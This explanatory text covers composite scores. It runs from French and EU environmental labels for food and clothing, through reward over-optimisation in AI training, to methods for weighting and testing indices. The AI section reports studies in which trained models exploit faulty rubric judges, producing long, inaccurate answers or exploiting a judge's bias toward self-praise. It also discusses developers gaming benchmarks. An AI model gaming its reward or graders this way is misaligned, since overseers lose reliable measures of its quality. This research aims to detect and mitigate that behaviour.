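Both start from Agribalyse, a public database with LCA results for about 2,500 typical foods. It gives one average figure for each food, regardless of how the farmer produced it. It also leaves out effects that vary with the farming method. In *L’Affichage Environnemental des Produits Alimentaires* (2021), the report of the trial's scientific council, Soler, Aggeri and colleagues note that the EU method does not estimate changes in biodiversity in the field. Agribalyse had also dropped human toxicity because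 the data were unreliable, so the health effects of pesticides had a weight of zero.

Eco-score dealt with these gaps by adding bonus points for things such as an organic label, while leaving the LCA result unchanged. Planet-score also changed the LCA itself. It lowered the weight of climate change from 21% to 12.9% by removing the EU's robustness factors, and it adjusted the figures for ammonia, pesticides and grazing land unsuitable for crops.

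The weights matter because farming methods involve trade-offs. Soler and colleagues give the example of moving pigs from slatted floors to straw, which reduces eutrophication but increases emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Removing the robustness factors lowers the ratio of climate change's weight to that of all eutrophication from 2.2 to 1.4, which favours straw.

Iddri's *Affichage environnemental alimentaire* (2021), from a French think tank on sustainable development, compares the results. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The approximate figures below come from adding up the points that Iddri gives for each step:

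| Food | LCA alone | Eco-score, organic | Planet-score, organic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | about 3 | about 28 | **68** |
| Chicken | 37 | **about 62** | about 42 |

Organic chicken scores much better than organic beef on Eco-score but much worse on Planet-score. The comparison somewhat favours beef, because the beef's Planet-score figure is for very extensive grazing, while the chicken is ordinary organic. About 45 of the points that beef gains on Planet-score come from changes to the LCA, and about 20 come from bonuses. Iddri doesn't separate the effect of the robustness factors from that of the other changes.

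Planet-score also separates farming methods much more sharply. Intensively farmed beef scores 0. Dairy products from intensive farms score 45, compared with 75 for those from standard organic farms and 91 for those from very extensive organic farms.

### How the bonuses worked

Eco-score's scale is logarithmic, so 20 points correspond to dividing a food's impact by between 1.6 and 2. The 15-point bonus for an organic label therefore has the same effect as dividing the impact by about 1.4 to 1.7. But other bonuses compete with it, and the total cannot exceed 25:

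| Food sold in France | Organic label | Transport | Country's environmental policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, conventional | 0 | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Italian, organic | 15 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 24.9 |
| French, organic | 15 | 15 | 4 | 34, cut to 25 |

Among French foods, the cap reduces the advantage of organic farming from 15 points to 6. A food can gain as many points for a short journey as for an organic label, although transport causes only about 5% of food's environmental impact and farming about 72%. Iddri explains that Eco-score's designers wanted to match what consumers believe about local food. Matching this belief makes the label more intuitive, but it reinforces a misconception that a label could help correct.

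The scale also produces odd results. Eco-score uses a separate formula for drinks, to help shoppers tell cow's milk from plant-based drinks. Semi-skimmed milk gets 54 points on that formula but would get 95 on the one for solid food. Camembert also gets 54, although its impact per kilogram is almost four times that of the milk.

Scoring each product separately also misses links between products. On LCA results alone, dairy products average 78 and beef about 3, so a shopper might give up beef and keep buying cheese. But more than half of the beef eaten in France comes from dairy herds. Iddri compared the scores with two sustainable farming scenarios, both of which halve dairy consumption. Changing the weights between impacts would not solve this, because the limit is on how many cattle the country keeps.

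### Objections and a third French score

Organic farmers and producers of grass-fed livestock criticised Agribalyse for missing the benefits of their methods. According to The Conversation's *Affichage environnemental*, Planet-score's supporters complained that the government's preferred approach, which drew on Eco-score, gave organic food worse marks.

The scientific council accepted part of this criticism. Soler and colleagues still wanted a single score based on the EU method, with a few temporary corrections. One was a new category for biodiversity in farm fields. It would need an estimate of how much each farming label helps wildlife, which research could improve. It would also need a weight relative to climate change and the other categories, which they called a choice for society. They declined to choose between the competing schemes.

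The government then developed a third score, Ecobalyse. In early 2023, at the request of the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir, it agreed to an independent review by five researchers. Their group, CESIAe (2023), examined Ecobalyse and its planned methods, including ways to account for biodiversity. ADEME, the French environment agency, states in its *FAQ : Affichage environnemental dans le secteur alimentaire* (2025) that neither private scheme fully meets the council's recommendations. In September 2025 the government was still consulting on Ecobalyse and had not settled how to check companies' calculations. It planned a label that would be voluntary at first, with indicators for biodiversity and pesticides that go beyond the EU method.

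### A clothing score that brands don't control

Since 1 October 2025, garments in France have been able to carry an official "environmental cost", according to the Ministère de l'Économie's *Vêtements*. Brands don't have to display it, but those that do must follow the government's rules.

The label gives impact points per garment and per 100 grams, and the two figures can rank clothes differently. For example, a 150-gram T-shirt with 900 points would have a lower total than a 500-gram jumper with 2,000, but more points per 100 grams (600 against 400). The total is more useful for someone choosing between two T-shirts, because a lighter shirt may need less material. The figure per 100 grams makes it easier to compare the materials and how manufacturers process them.

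A weakness of voluntary labels is that a company can leave off a bad score. This happened with Nutri-Score, a French nutrition label with grades from A to E. The yoghurt drink Actimel had an A or a B until a new scoring formula lowered its grade to D, although the drink had not changed. Its maker, Danone, began removing the label from the bottles in September 2024 (Le Courrier de France, *Nutri-Score*, 2026).

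The clothing scheme limits this kind of exit. Intertek's *France approves environmental cost labeling for textiles* reports that retailers and campaign groups may publish a brand's score without the brand's approval. That gives brands a reason to supply accurate data themselves. R3 and Bpifrance's *Affichage environnemental* (2026), a study of small and medium-sized clothing firms, reports that by April 2026 some companies had adopted the label but were facing major challenges.

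### Do the EU clothing rules favour polyester?

The official announcement of the EU's 2025 clothing and footwear rules said they "treat all materials equally", according to the European Office of Cyprus' *New EU rules for measuring environmental impact of clothes and shoes*. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, disputes this in *Environmental Footprint Methods* (2026). One objection is that the rules divide a garment's impact by its number of uses, which favours synthetic fibres because they do best in durability tests.

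The invented example below compares a polyester jumper and a wool one, each with a lifetime impact of 120 points:

| Assumption about use | Polyester, points per use | Wool, points per use |
|---|---|---|
| Durability test predicts 60 and 50 uses | **2.0** | 2.4 |
| Owner tires of both after 40 uses | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Owner wears polyester 40 times and wool 80 times | 3.0 | **1.5** |

EEB argues that people often discard clothes because of fashion, fit or price, long before they wear out. This is a good reason not to use a laboratory test to predict how long people will wear a garment. But proving that the rules rank polyester too high would require data on how long people keep each kind of garment, which EEB does not provide.

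EEB's other objection is that the EU score leaves out some impacts, such as the microplastics that synthetic clothes shed. texfash's *European Commission Approves PEF Rules for Textiles and Apparel* points out that the rules include a partial assessment of fibre fragments, but companies report this separately, so it has a weight of zero in the single score. The same is true of biodiversity, which the separate information covers only with a rough proxy, the share of certified organic material.

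EEB also complains that members of the group that wrote the rules had to pay a high fee to vote. The announcement emphasises that industry, campaign groups and national bodies all had input. These claims are compatible, since an organisation can comment without being able to afford a vote. EEB says even free votes would not be enough, because campaign groups and public authorities also need long-term funding to follow such technical work.

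Despite these criticisms, EEB supports using the method to find where a product does the most harm. It wants the EU Ecolabel, which adds requirements to such assessments, to remain the main sign of a good product. If regulators display a single score, EEB wants at least the three most relevant impacts shown beside it.

### The next version of the EU method

A revision of the EU method would change the scores of products that have not changed, as the new formula did for Actimel. The European Commission put options for the revision to its technical advisers in June 2025 and received 16 comments. Not everyone addressed every option:

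| Option | Response |
|---|---|
| Remove the robustness factors | 2 in favour, 8 against |
| Base the weights on areas of protection | 6 against, some of them open to it with more guidance |
| Use different weights for different sectors | 3 open to it, but no general support |
| Add bonus or penalty points | None clearly in favour |

Respondents who wanted to keep the robustness factors thought the factors gave useful information for interpreting the impacts. Planet-score's designers had removed them because they thought even the supposedly reliable indicators had flaws. The advisers' main concern about bonus points was that they could bias an LCA. Eco Food Choice, a European food-labelling project, had considered a bonus for organic food but left it out for the time being because the size and weight of the biodiversity benefit were too subjective.

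In September 2025 the Commission proposed two new impact categories, one for the effect of land use on biodiversity and one for microplastics. Biodiversity could get its own weight because the original survey had asked about it. Microplastics would get part of the toxicity categories' weight, though the details were still under discussion.

The three toxicity categories have 5.9% of the total weight. If microplastics were added and the four categories split that weight equally, each would get about 1.5%, compared with 21% for climate change. This avoids giving pollution more weight merely because the list is longer. But it assumes that toxic substances and microplastics together matter no more than toxic substances did alone, which the panels were not asked to judge.

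The Commission also proposed adding up the score in two steps, first within each area of protection and then across the three areas:

$$S = \sum_e V_e \sum_i u_{i,e}\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the normalised result for impact $i$, $u_{i,e}$ is its weight within area $e$, and $V_e$ is the weight of that area. If $\sum_e V_e u_{i,e}$ equals the old weight for every impact, the total stays the same and readers also see three subtotals. If the Commission chooses new area weights, rankings can change. The proposal mentions different sets of weights to help people interpret results, so it could lead to the kind of weighting that six respondents had opposed.

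Another proposal would let the rules for some uses apply weights only to the most relevant or reliable impacts, with a justification, and leave the rest out of the score. A producer group that helps write those rules would have an interest in which impacts stay.

The Commission called it premature to add bonus points to the EU method. France planned to supplement the method with other indicators and expected full alignment to take about five years. Until then, the same food could have different French and EU scores.

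The Commission planned to test the new normalisation data in 2026 and left a full review of the weights for later. In March 2026, EEB still described a method with 16 impact categories. In May, JRC's *Environmental Footprint* page still directed users to the 2021 recommendation.

### What companies do without a common score

The best argument for an official score is that private ones will exist anyway. Iddri warned in 2021 that if the government made no decision, Yuka and others would decide for themselves what counts as sustainable food. The Belgian supermarket chain Colruyt already uses Eco-score, which no law regulates, according to écoconso, a Belgian advice service. Shoppers may then see several scores based on different weights, and a company can choose the one that rates its product highest.

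Competition between scores has some benefits. Planet-score exposed what the Eco-score approach missed about grazing, a problem that might have stayed hidden if there had been only one official score from early on. But the two scores give shoppers opposite advice about organic beef and chicken, and few people will read the methodology to find out why.

Even when companies all use the same formula, they still have some choice over the data. Soler and colleagues point out that a producer whose food does more harm than average has little reason to replace the database's average figure with its own. They recommend adjusting the average for known features such as the recipe, packaging and origin, even when the company supplies no data. An app could then use public information to estimate a product's score even if its maker didn't want it scored.

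## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the combined score?

A score that ranks existing systems well can become unreliable when training adjusts a model thousands of times to raise that score. Suppose chatbots that write longer answers are usually more careful. An evaluator can then use length as a rough sign of care. But a developer who rewards length in training may get long, careless answers, which were rare among the chatbots the evaluator had seen.

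A reward can fail in this way because it leaves out something people care about, or because it measures badly something it includes.

### An attribute missing from the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose reward covers only some of the attributes people value. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing one can mean reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The system keeps increasing the reward until it can go no further.

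Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue $a$, quality of engagement $q$, diversity of content $v$ and community well-being $w$:

$$U = a + q + v + w, \qquad a^2 + q^2 + v^2 + w^2 \le 100$$

They reward only revenue and quality. With an invented starting point and floors of zero, training might go like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
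|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | **14.14** | 14.14 |

The reward rises throughout, while the true value peaks and then falls below its starting level. The true value falls by 1.86 points as the reward gains its last 0.14 points.

The paper's first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum. If well-being, a missing attribute, were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue. That would earn a higher reward, so the process would not have converged. The theorem holds for any continuous reward that rises with each attribute it includes, so changing the weights cannot prevent this outcome.

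A missing attribute at its floor can be a disaster, and the second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must have a very low floor. Training then ends below any given value, however low, if that floor is low enough.

The theorem's most important assumption is that reducing an attribute the reward omits always frees resources to increase one it includes. If clear writing also made answers more accurate, a reward for accuracy alone would not reduce clarity to its minimum. The theorem also assumes that training runs to the end, whereas a developer could stop at the second row of the table. The theorem does not require measurement error, and the reward in the example measures revenue and quality perfectly.

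### Errors that training seeks out

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effects of optimising against an inaccurate measure. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, a design that later ensemble experiments borrowed. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then raised the scores that the smaller models gave, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

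They measured how far the answers had drifted from the original model's with $d$, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the KL divergence). The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

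True quality can fall only if the errors are worse in the unusual answers that training finds. Plain random error cannot explain the fall, because under the same assumptions as the shrinkage formula for noisy toxicity data, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the measured gain. Such error makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking or informing. The researchers judged quality by averaging other automatic measures. Training on either reward alone raised quality and then lowered it. Because the rewards were correlated, the best levels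 for the two combined differed from the peaks found separately. A designer who finds a safe level for one reward may therefore have to find a new one after adding another reward.

### What happens with a long list of criteria

These older experiments used small models and one or two rewards. Developers now often train on rubrics, which can have dozens of criteria for a single question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded them in others. A panel of three leading models, not used in training, checked the grades.

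Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was to accept half of a two-part criterion. For example, a judge might give full credit to an answer that advises a patient to see a doctor when the criterion also required a warning about a drug.

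A better judge did not solve the problem of attributes missing from the rubric. After the model's medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three judges preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

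The rubric explains much of this. About 90% of its weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A long answer can meet many of the criteria that reward inclusion, but answers also made more false claims as they got longer.

The judges without a rubric may be wrong. The same model kept improving until the end of training on HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight is also for what an answer contains, so it may miss the same problems as the rubric. Having human doctors compare whole answers would be a better test than either the judges or HealthBench.

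### Does adding proxies help?

Adding a missing attribute to the reward can help substantially. If the platform's designers also reward well-being, training ends with a true value of 17.3 instead of 14.1. If they reward all four attributes equally, it ends at 20, the highest possible. But if they instead add a second measure of revenue, such as clicks alongside viewing time, the reward becomes $2a + q$ and the true value ends at 13.4, below the original 14.1.

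Near-duplicates also give training more chances to exploit the same weakness. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that no single trick would always pay. A stronger judge, which the training did not use, graded the models on separate benchmarks. These are its scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
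|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

In the medical run with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score on the same test kept climbing to 72%. Leaving out criteria slowed the decline in the stronger judge's score but did not stop it. The peak scores were similar either way, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from leaving criteria out.

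If three criteria ask for almost the same thing, leaving out half the criteria at random removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving out similar criteria together, which gave better results in both fields and at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

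Adding a sound proxy to a faulty one does not necessarily stop a model from exploiting the faulty one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined a sound judge with one that had a known bias towards answers that praise themselves, and models trained on the combined score reliably exploited the bias.

### Fifteen criteria, all at once or in stages

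A designer with many criteria can also choose when each one enters the reward. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 15 criteria, including accuracy, candour, creativity and ethical compliance. Its method adds them one at a time, starting with those that proved hardest in a trial run, and introduces the next when scores on the current ones are steady or a time limit runs out. It keeps all earlier criteria in the reward and gives more weight to those on which an answer scores badly.

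They tested two models on 16 benchmark measures that they had not used as rewards. The last column leaves out the two measures from OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much:

| Model | Training | Average of 16 | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | All criteria at once | 39.3 | **40.7** |
| Qwen3-0.6B | In stages | **44.8** | 40.3 |
| Llama3-8B | All criteria at once | 57.6 | 59.4 |
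| Llama3-8B | In stages | **62.9** | **60.6** |

Most of the advantage comes from those two measures. A version with the adaptive weights but without the rules for steadiness did nearly as well as the full method on one of them and much better than the usual method on the other, so the weighting may explain more of the advantage than the timing does. The staged method looks better when we count wins instead of averaging scores. With the smaller model, it beat the usual method on 9 measures and lost on 5, and with the larger model, it won on 11 and lost on 5. Each result comes from a single run with automatic grading, so the evidence for stages is suggestive at best.

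Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found a clearer reason to change the reward over time. When they trained a model to write stories using one criterion, such as plot coherence, its score on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest half the weight. They also tried replacing absolute grades with comparisons between pairs of stories. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's:

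| Criteria | Absolute grades | Comparisons in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added one at a time | 55.7% | **73.9%** |

For stories, adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with paired comparisons, which accounted for most of the gain. Professional annotators preferred the stories from the full method 70.5% of the time, so the gain was not limited to the judge model's grades. On health questions, adding criteria gradually helped even with absolute grades, raising the improvement over the untrained model from 8.3% to 13.4%, and paired comparisons added only about one point more. The researchers suggest that health criteria are easier to grade on an absolute scale.

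### Caps and limits on drift

The best capping method that Moskovitz and colleagues tried kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to reach its useful level. These runs also held up better than ordinary training when the researchers trained for three times as long. But setting the levels 10% too high or too low made the results worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* deals with uncertainty about the levels by repeating the trial run several times and using the most cautious level.

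*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a cap on the reward that can be set without a trial run. The reward is the estimated probability that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer, so it cannot exceed 1. If the answer's raw score is 3 points above the reference, the reward is 0.95, and raising the lead to 6 points adds less than 0.05. This removes most of the incentive to chase extreme scores. However, GRPO and other algorithms that divide by the group's standard deviation can magnify those small differences again.

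Limiting drift from the starting model is a blunter remedy. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for drift worked like stopping training early, and did not improve the true score at any given distance from the original model. When Motwani and colleagues added such a penalty, their model's win rate fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, about the same as with no training. The penalty may have been too strong, but the result shows that limiting drift can block good changes along with bad ones.

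Such a limit can also fail to block bad changes if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one kind of nonsense earns a million points. A model that writes it once in 10,000 answers gains 100 points on average, although its behaviour has hardly changed.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, gains in a suitably chosen reward are real gains if the system must leave every attribute missing from the reward unchanged. This condition is difficult to meet because designers would have to protect attributes they have not listed.

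### Knowing when to stop

The training reward is a poor guide to when training should stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. A held-out measure, which training never uses, can reveal the difference but costs more. The stronger judge in the dropout experiments cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps.

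As with ensembles, a held-out judge helps only if it misses different errors from the judge used in training. The panel in the medical experiment caught many of the weak judge's mistakes, but when it used the same rubric, it still gave higher scores to the longer, less accurate answers. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until the held-out score improves, that score gradually becomes a target too.

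Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training teaches the model what the rubric asks for, the gap shrinks. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, the signal tracks what the rubric is meant to reward, so it cannot reveal an attribute that the rubric leaves out.

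Designers can also change the reward instead of stopping. In the platform example, an extra point matters most for whichever attribute is scarcest relative to its cost. It is right to reward revenue and quality at the start, when each is at 1, but not after all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly updating the reward to target the attributes that matter most at the time guarantees improvement, as long as the system wastes no resources and the updates are frequent enough. People must still be able to see the attributes that the reward leaves out. *MetaRubric* (2026) automates part of this process by revising and reweighting criteria in response to the model's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

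### Training towards a benchmark

A public leaderboard can act as a reward for a whole company. A developer might train a model on the test answers, train it on similar tasks, or make many versions and keep the one with the highest score. Picking the highest scorer can mislead even an honest developer. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.3 points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 questions. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average.

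Training on tasks similar to those in the benchmark is harder to judge. If the benchmark resembles real work, this training may improve the abilities users need. The developer can check whether it has by testing the model on new tasks that require the same abilities but have a different format and source. A large gain on the benchmark with little gain on the new tasks suggests that the model has mostly learned patterns specific to the benchmark.

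The rule for combining results affects where developers put their effort. In this invented example, a developer has 100 units of effort, and each unit adds one point to any ability, starting from zero. The index gives coding 50% of the weight, mathematics 30% and writing 20%, and it does not measure honesty. The table shows how the developer would get the highest index score:

| Rule | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Honesty |
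|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |

In practice, each ability gets harder to improve as work on it progresses, so a weighted sum would rarely lead to such an extreme result. It still favours whichever ability gains the most index points per unit of effort, while the other two rules discourage neglecting any measured ability. None of the three rules gives the developer a reason to work on honesty.

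Ranking by mean win rate can also make leaked test answers less useful, as the BIG-Bench Hard calculation showed. Private questions make leaks less likely, but a developer can still train on similar tasks, and keeping the questions secret doesn't help with abilities the benchmark never tests.

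## How can a designer build, test and report a combined score?

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out ten steps for building indices that rank countries, from defining the concept to drawing the charts. It recommends that designers document each step as they finish it, because a choice that suits one step can conflict with a choice in another. Laurent and colleagues advise life cycle assessment (LCA) analysts to check that a study is complete and consistent before testing how sensitive its results are. Most of this advice also applies to combining metrics into an AI objective.

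### Start with the decision

A designer should first write down who will use the score and what they will use it to choose. Suppose a company is choosing a public chatbot from systems A, B and C in the opening section. It wants people to complete their tasks and get true answers, and it doesn't want the chatbot to help anyone hurt others. If the company were instead choosing an internal tool that gets only harmless requests, it could leave out the refusal score.

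The next step is to match each proxy to an outcome. The OECD handbook recommends starting from what the designer wants to measure rather than from the available data. Unlike a list of benchmarks, a list of desired outcomes shows which outcomes have no proxy. The handbook also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. An innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products gives a country credit for spending more to get the same result. A score for how safely chatbots behave would have a similar fault if it counted the developer's safety staff.

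A designer also needs a rule for missing results. People with high incomes are less likely to report them, and according to the handbook, no statistical test can detect whether data are missing for this kind of reason. AI developers may likewise skip tests on which their models do badly. If a model scores 80, 80 and 40, leaving out the last result raises its average from 67 to 80. The evaluator can run the missing test, or show the average with both a low and a high guess for the missing score.

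### Remove duplicates

*BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Scores on two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same information twice. Removing MMLU-Pro left most of the order unchanged but moved the top model to fourth place.

The researchers also looked for the four benchmarks that best reproduced the full ranking. The best set included both BBH and MMLU-Pro, probably because keeping both preserved the double counting in the full ranking. Agreement with the full ranking is therefore a poor way to judge a shorter list.

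Correlation alone cannot show that two metrics are duplicates. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, both measures of e-business, had a correlation of 0.88, but they may still describe different things. A designer should ask whether one metric could change without the other, and whether anyone would care if it did. Two similar coding tests can probably share one weight. Knowledge and honesty scores might also rise together among current models, but they need separate weights because a developer could train a model that scores higher on knowledge and lower on honesty.

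### Choose the scale, weights and limits together

In both weighted sums and geometric means, the weights are exchange rates, although the handbook notes that people usually think of them as measures of importance. The company should therefore set the weights by deciding which specific trades it would accept. Suppose it would give up two points of task success to gain one point of refusal, and one point to gain one point of accuracy. On raw percentages, the weights are then 25% for task success, 50% for refusal and 25% for accuracy, and B ranks first with 84.3.

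If the company later rescales each metric from 0 to 1, it must multiply each weight by the metric's range, which is 15, 35 or 8 points. The weights become 16%, 75% and 9%, and B stays first. If it keeps the old weights, C ranks first with 0.59, while A and B tie at 0.50.

The company also has to decide which failures should rule out a system, however well it scores elsewhere. A minimum refusal score of 80 would reject A. The company should set such a limit before seeing the results, because afterwards it may be tempted to pick one that its favourite system passes.

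### Compare each weight with its influence

A metric's stated weight can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, measure influence with the correlation ratio:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the combined score and $x_i$ is the metric. To get $S_i$, the analyst plots the score against the metric, fits a smooth curve, and divides the variance of the curve's values by the variance of the scores. If the curve is a straight line, $S_i$ is the squared correlation. Dividing each $S_i$ by the sum of all the $S_i$ makes the values comparable with the weights.

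Suppose two uncorrelated metrics have equal weights and standard deviations of 5 and 20. Their influences are 25/425 and 400/425, or 6% and 94%. If the two metrics instead rose and fell together perfectly, each would have an influence of 50% whatever the weights. Becker and colleagues found large gaps in three real indices:

| Index | Stated weights | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Governance Index, 58 countries | 0.40 for reporting practices, 0.20 for each of three others | 0.30 for reporting practices, 0.21 to 0.28 for the others |
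| Good Country Index, 125 countries | 0.14 for each of seven components | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Water Retention Index, 4,789 drainage basins | 0.20 for each of five components | 0.10 to 0.31 |

They then searched for weights that would produce the intended influence. Weights between 0.10 and 0.29 were enough for the water index, whose components were only weakly correlated. For the governance index, one component needed a weight of −0.46, so a country would have lost points for having better safeguards. When the researchers allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices, and South Africa fell 31 places. Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly.

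A gap between a metric's weight and its influence is not always a fault. If every chatbot refuses between 98% and 99% of harmful requests, refusal should barely affect their ranking, however much it matters. The diagnostic is most useful for finding surprises, such as a metric with a small weight that determines most of the ranking.

The analyst should also look at the plots, because $S_i$ doesn't show whether a curve rises or falls. In the Good Country Index, countries that did better on peace and security tended to have slightly lower overall scores. Similarly, in the chatbot example with equal weights on raw percentages, system A has the highest task success but the lowest total, although three systems are too few for a reliable statistic.

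### Try all possible weights

When people can't agree on the weights, an analyst can test how much the disagreement matters. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) describes a method that explores all possible weights and records every rank. A computer draws many sets of weights, ranks the options under each set, and calculates rank acceptability:

$$b_{jq} = \frac{\text{number of draws in which option } j \text{ takes rank } q}{\text{number of draws}}$$

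To give every set of weights the same chance, the computer draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each metric and calculates

$$w_i = \frac{-\ln u_i}{\sum_k (-\ln u_k)}$$

With only three metrics, the shares can also be worked out exactly. Let $t$ be the weight on task success and $f$ the weight on refusal, which leaves $1-t-f$ for accuracy. On raw percentages, the three scores are

$$S_A = 80 + 10t - 20f, \qquad S_B = 72 + 3t + 23f, \qquad S_C = 78 + 2t + 4f$$

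On a graph of $t$ against $f$, all possible weights form a triangle. The lines where two systems tie divide it into regions, and each region's share of the area is the share of weights that give a particular ranking. The same calculation after min-max rescaling gives the right half of the table:

| System | Raw: first | Raw: second | Raw: last | Rescaled: first | Rescaled: second | Rescaled: last |
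|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 6% | 57% | **65%** | 10% | 25% |
| B | **49%** | 8% | 43% | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| C | 14% | 86% | under 1% | 17% | 82% | under 1% |

C rarely ranks first but almost never ranks last, so a company that mainly wants to avoid a bad choice might prefer it to B, which ranks last under 43% of the raw weights.

These percentages depend on how the scores are scaled and how the weights are drawn, so they are not the chance that a system is best. Both halves of the table cover the same exchange rates, but rescaling changes how often each one occurs, enough to make A the most frequent winner instead of B. To test how an index correlates with other variables, the OECD handbook suggests drawing each weight between 0 and 1 and dividing by the total, which produces more nearly equal weights. On raw percentages, this method would put B first 58% of the time, A 27% and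 C 15%. In *BenchScope*, the leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when they were very uneven.

The shares also depend on which options are in the comparison. If the company rejects A for failing the refusal limit, C comes first under 51% of the raw weights, up from 14%, and B comes first under 49%. Most of the weights that put A first also put C above B.

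A little agreement about values can do more than thousands of draws. If everyone accepts that a point of refusal is worth at least as much as a point on either other metric, B ranks first under every remaining set of weights. Software described by van Valkenhoef can draw weights under constraints like this. It also calculates central weights, the average of all the weights that put an option first. On raw percentages, these are:

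| System | Task success | Refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| B | 24% | 53% | 23% |
| C | 20% | 23% | 57% |

Someone who supports A can see that the typical weights that make A win give refusal only about a tenth of the total, and decide whether that seems reasonable.

A break-even calculation, which Laurent and colleagues recommend for LCA, is easier to explain. Suppose the scores are raw percentages, and task success and accuracy have equal weights. A ranks first if refusal has less than 21% of the weight, C if it has between 21% and 30%, and B if it has more. Weighting all three metrics equally gives refusal 33%, so B ranks first, but cutting refusal's weight by 4 percentage points would put C first.

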